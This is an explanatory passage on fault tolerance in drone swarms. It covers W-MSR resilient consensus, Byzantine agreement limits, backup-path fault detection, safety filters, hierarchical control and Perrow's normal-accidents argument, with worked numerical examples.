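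The designer first chooses F, the number of faulty neighbours that each drone should tolerate. At every update, a drone discards the F highest of the values that lie above its own. If there are fewer than F such values, it discards them all. It does the same with the lowest values below its own, and then averages the rest with its own value:

xᵢ(t+1) = [xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ xⱼ(t)]/(1 + n)

The sum covers only the n neighbours whose values drone i has kept. (The general rule also allows unequal weights.)

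Suppose five drones all exchange headings. Four healthy ones start at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and the fifth is stuck at 90. With F = 1, the drone at 0 discards 90 and averages 0, 10, 20 and 30, which gives 15. The drone at 10 discards 90 above and 0 below, and averages 10, 20 and 30, which gives 20. The other two healthy drones also get 20.

| Update | Healthy drones, ordinary averaging | Healthy drones, W-MSR |
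|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 0, 10, 20, 30 |
| 1 | all 30 | 15, 20, 20, 20 |
| 2 | all 42 | 18.8, 20, 20, 20 |
| 3 | all 51.6 | 19.7, 20, 20, 20 |
| 10 | all 81.9 | all 20.0 |

The healthy drones settle at 20 degrees, although the average of their starting headings is 15. W-MSR guarantees only that they agree on a value between their lowest and highest starting values. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013), LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues consider this guarantee sufficient where any value in that range is acceptable. A faulty drone can still shift the result within the range. If the fifth drone were stuck at 25 degrees, for example, the others would settle at 19.3.

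The rule also needs a network with enough links in the right places. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two separate groups of drones, at least one drone in one of the groups has r or more neighbours outside its own group. They proved that W-MSR works if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no healthy drone has more than F faulty neighbours. For F = 1, some drone in one of the groups has at least three neighbours outside its group. At most one of them is faulty, and the rule discards at most one healthy value on that side, so at least one healthy value still moves the drone towards the others.

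The five drones in the example meet this condition. Of any two separate groups, the smaller has at most two members, and each member has at least three neighbours outside the group. The earlier line of three drones does not meet the condition. With F = 1, the drones at its ends would discard the only value they receive, and the middle drone would discard both of its neighbours' values. The stuck drone could no longer mislead the others, but they would never agree.

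Having many links does not guarantee that a swarm will agree. Suppose ten drones form two groups of five, and each drone has a link to the other four in its group and to one drone in the other group. This network is well connected, since an opponent would have to remove five drones to split it. But if one group flies on a heading of 0 degrees and the other on a heading of 90, each drone receives only one value that differs from its own and discards it. The groups therefore never agree, even though no drone is faulty.

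*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) presents a computer-checked proof for W-MSR. The check revealed that the original main theorem was imprecisely worded and its proof lacked several steps. The corrected proof makes the rule more trustworthy, but the rule still depends on the network condition, which a swarm can stop meeting as its drones move apart.

### Why Byzantine agreement needs more members

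A Byzantine fault is one in which a member sends wrong or inconsistent information while appearing to work. The worst case is a drone that sends different values to different neighbours. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that if members can also misreport each other's messages, a group needs at least 3F + 1 members to reach exact agreement despite F faulty ones. Tolerating one faulty drone therefore requires at least four members, and tolerating two requires at least seven.

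Suppose three drones have to choose landing site A or B, and drone 3 sends "A" to drone 1 and "B" to drone 2. Drone 2 then tells drone 1 that it received "B". Drone 1 cannot tell whether drone 3 contradicted itself or drone 2 is misreporting. With four drones, the three that receive drone 3's messages can tell each other what they received. If they received A, B and A, all three can choose A, the majority value. Digital signatures reduce the number of drones required, because a drone cannot alter a signed message without the others noticing.

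W-MSR needs fewer members if a faulty drone sends everyone the same value, as a radio broadcast normally does. In a fully connected group, 2F + 1 members are then enough, so a group of five can tolerate two faulty drones if F is set to 2. If a faulty drone can send each neighbour a different value, W-MSR also needs at least 3F + 1 members. Classical agreement gives every healthy member exactly the same decision after a fixed number of rounds, which suits a choice between landing sites. W-MSR instead brings headings or speeds gradually closer together, and the drones exchange values only with their neighbours.

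Neither method helps if most of the drones share an error. Suppose magnetic interference turns the headings of four drones to 90 degrees, while the fifth has a correct heading of 20. With F = 1, the fifth drone discards one of the four false values and averages the other three with its own, which moves its heading to 72.5 degrees in a single update. Classical agreement would also fail, since it assumes that more than two thirds of the members are healthy.

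Comparing a drone's behaviour with the group's would not help either when most of the drones share a problem. At Docklands, wind blew most of the fleet out of position, so a drone holding its place would have looked unusual. A swarm can detect a shared problem only by comparing itself with something outside the group, such as a landmark, a different kind of navigation sensor or a fixed wind limit. O'Keeffe (2024) suggests comparing drones both with each other and with a model of normal behaviour prepared in advance.

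### Backup paths for intermittent faults

W-MSR combines values from many neighbours, but a drone in a precise formation may depend on just one or two for its position. Oğuz and colleagues simulated formations of 20 robots in which position data passed from a leader through intermediate robots. Their method lets a robot switch to another source of this data while a fault lasts, without excluding any robot.

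The robots prepare backup paths before anything goes wrong. Each looks for robots within radio range that are closer to the leader than it is and that do not already have a direct link to it. It then chooses the one with the lowest cost:

sᵢ = minⱼ(sⱼ + aᵢⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the estimated weight of the path from candidate j to the leader, and aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link to j, which rises if j already serves many others. The robots repeat this calculation until the values stop changing. In one formation, robot 11 normally received its data through robots 4 and 8, with a backup path through robots 3 and 6. When Oğuz and colleagues removed up to nine of the 20 robots, the remaining robots always found new backup paths, most of them no more than two links longer than the normal path.

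To detect a fault, a robot compares the data from the two paths with a likelihood-ratio test, which calculates how much better a fault explains the data than ordinary noise alone. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the backup path gives a distance of 2.0 metres. If the normal path gives 2.3 metres, an offset of 0.3 metres explains the reading about 90 times as well as noise does. If it gives 2.1 metres, the ratio is only 1.6, and the robot has little reason to suspect a fault. The real test uses batches of readings. If at least half of the backup paths indicate a fault, the robot switches to one of them, and it switches back when the readings have settled.

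Detection worked much better for frequent faults than for rare ones. With one faulty source, the robots detected about 22% of faults when the fault probability was 1%, and about 90% when it was 50%. With two faulty sources, the corresponding figures were 34% and over 90%. A central monitor with data from every robot was 10 to 30 percentage points more accurate when faults were rare or radio noise was heavy.

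False alarms were also most common when faults were rare, as faults should be in a well-maintained swarm. With one faulty source, a fault probability of 1% and little radio noise, the robots detected 27% of faults and had a false-alarm rate of 33%. If these rates apply to each check, 1,000 checks would include about ten faults, of which the robots would detect about three, and would produce about 330 false alarms. That many false alarms would be intolerable if each one removed a robot from the swarm, but here an alarm only makes a robot use another path for a while, which does little harm if that path is sound.

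Oğuz and colleagues also simulated a formation of 200 robots. Without protection, the formation broke down completely within 25 seconds at a fault probability of 10%. With backup paths, almost every robot kept its place until a 20-second burst raised the probability to 35%. About half the robots had lost their place by the end of the burst, and just over 30 robots were still in formation at the end of the run.

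The method assumes that the leader and at least one path have no faults. All the backup paths start at the leader, so if its position is wrong, they all deliver the same error and comparing them doesn't reveal it. The tests covered values that were off by some amount, but not values stuck at one number. Oğuz and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real robots.

### Overriding an unsafe command

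Whatever causes a bad command, a drone can check it before the motors carry it out. A safety filter is a small program that does this by comparing each command with a safety limit and making the smallest change needed to stay within it. It can check commands from a flocking rule, a learned policy or a leader.

For example, suppose two drones must stay at least 3 metres apart. If d is the distance between them, the margin is h = d − 3. The filter requires that the margin never shrink faster than a set rate:

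dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α = 0.5 per second, the drones may approach each other at up to 5 metres per second when they are 13 metres apart, at up to 2 metres per second when they are 7 metres apart, and not at all when they are 3 metres apart. If a flocking rule makes a drone approach a hovering neighbour at 4 metres per second from 7 metres away, the filter cuts the speed to 2 metres per second. It does not change sideways movement. Engineers call a function such as h a control barrier function.

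Such a filter could have protected the healthy drone that followed a faulty neighbour into an obstacle in the simulations by Yao and colleagues. The drone's own sensors were working, so its filter would have had the correct distance to the obstacle. The filter fails if its data is wrong. For example, if a neighbour reports its position as 5 metres further away than it is, a filter that lets drones come within 3 metres of each other won't prevent a collision, because the drones will collide when the calculated distance is still 5 metres.

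A wider margin covers small position errors. If each drone's position may be wrong by 2 metres, the filter should keep a calculated distance of 7 metres instead of 3. To cover errors of up to 10 metres in each drone, it would need 23 metres, which is too far apart for a dense swarm. Drones that measure the distance directly with a camera or laser don't have to rely on reported positions, but these sensors also have faults and blind spots.

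A filter also cannot keep a drone safe when every command is unsafe. A drone surrounded by others may be unable to move away from one without approaching another, and a drone that has lost a motor may be unable to carry out the corrected command. Two filters can also create a deadlock by stopping their drones in front of each other.

### Does some central authority make a swarm safer?

A central monitor detects faults more accurately, but its loss can disable the whole swarm. Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms*, propose a compromise in which the robots build a temporary hierarchy themselves. One robot at the top, the "brain", makes decisions for the group. The other robots relay information up to it and instructions back down, so the brain communicates directly with only a few of them.

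No robot has to be the brain permanently. If the brain fails, the robots directly below it become the heads of smaller hierarchies, which can then merge under a new brain. A hierarchy can also split on purpose, for example to search two places at once. Zhu and colleagues tested the system with real ground robots and quadcopters on missions that included search and rescue and a choice between two options. They also simulated up to 250 robots, and tested how the system handled failures in simulation and with real robots.

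The stable links of such a hierarchy are what make the backup-path method possible, since a robot can compare sources only if it has a steady set of them. Each arrangement still has its own weaknesses:

| Arrangement | What it does well | What it fails at |
|---|---|---|
| Full centralisation | Compares data from all drones and detects brief faults accurately | Surviving the loss of the centre or its radio links; growing without delay |
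| Full decentralisation | Keeps working after the loss of any one drone | Detecting faults accurately and reacting quickly as a group |
| Temporary hierarchy | Replaces a lost leader and provides stable links for checks | Recognising a leader that still works but gives wrong instructions |

The last weakness is a partial failure of the brain, the drone that leads the swarm. The other drones notice and replace a brain that stops transmitting, but one with a false position keeps transmitting, and the whole group follows it. To detect this, several followers would need independent position estimates and a rule for voting the brain out. Voting would be prone to false alarms, like any other fault detection, and a wrong vote would be more disruptive because it would reorganise the whole group.

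A central leader helps most with decisions that need information from the whole swarm and can wait a few seconds, such as calling off a flight because the wind is rising everywhere. It also gives a human a clear way to send a stop order to every drone. Each drone should avoid collisions on its own, because it cannot wait for messages from a leader. A leader makes the swarm safer only if the drones can still keep apart and land without one.

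### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied nuclear power stations, chemical plants and similar systems run by people. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems need central and local control at the same time, and that no organisation can fully provide both. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see directly, so the people closest to the trouble need the freedom to investigate and improvise. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, so people have to carry out prepared orders immediately and without discussion. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both kinds of control, and Perrow concluded that serious accidents in it are inevitable, however careful the staff.

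In a dense drone swarm, a swerve can reach the next drone in less than a second, so the drones need a response set in advance. But the swerve may be due to a gust, a false position or a wrong setting, and each requires a different remedy.

Researchers who studied what they called high-reliability organisations disagreed with Perrow. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, observed flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with few serious accidents. Authority followed rank in routine work but passed to whoever had the relevant skill in busy periods, when even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations. The crews appeared to combine central and local control by switching between them.

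Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) supports Perrow. Sagan examined the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, which was considered highly reliable, and found a series of dangerous near-accidents. A good safety record may therefore be partly due to luck. Aircraft carriers are also less tightly coupled than they seem, since a jet that misses its landing can usually try again.

Like the carrier crews, a drone swarm can be designed to give central and local control different tasks. A safety filter can act within a tenth of a second while a leader revises the plan every few seconds. This division handles the conflict between obeying and improvising better than a human organisation can. But drones lack the crews' training and don't understand why a rule exists, so they cannot improvise when a fault falls outside their rules.

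Combining safety measures also makes the swarm more complex, which was part of Perrow's warning. Suppose a filter correctly stops a healthy drone behind an obstacle. Its neighbours detect that it has stopped moving with the group, vote that it is faulty and send it home. When it leaves, a relay path breaks, and the drones beyond it start their lost-link failsafe. Each measure has worked as intended, but together they have removed several healthy drones. Designers therefore have to test the measures together as well as one at a time.

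Designers can also loosen the coupling between drones by spacing them farther apart. If the distance between two drones is shrinking by 5 metres per second, starting 10 metres apart instead of 5 gives them one more second to react. However, the swarm then takes up more space, and fewer drones can pass through a narrow gap each minute.
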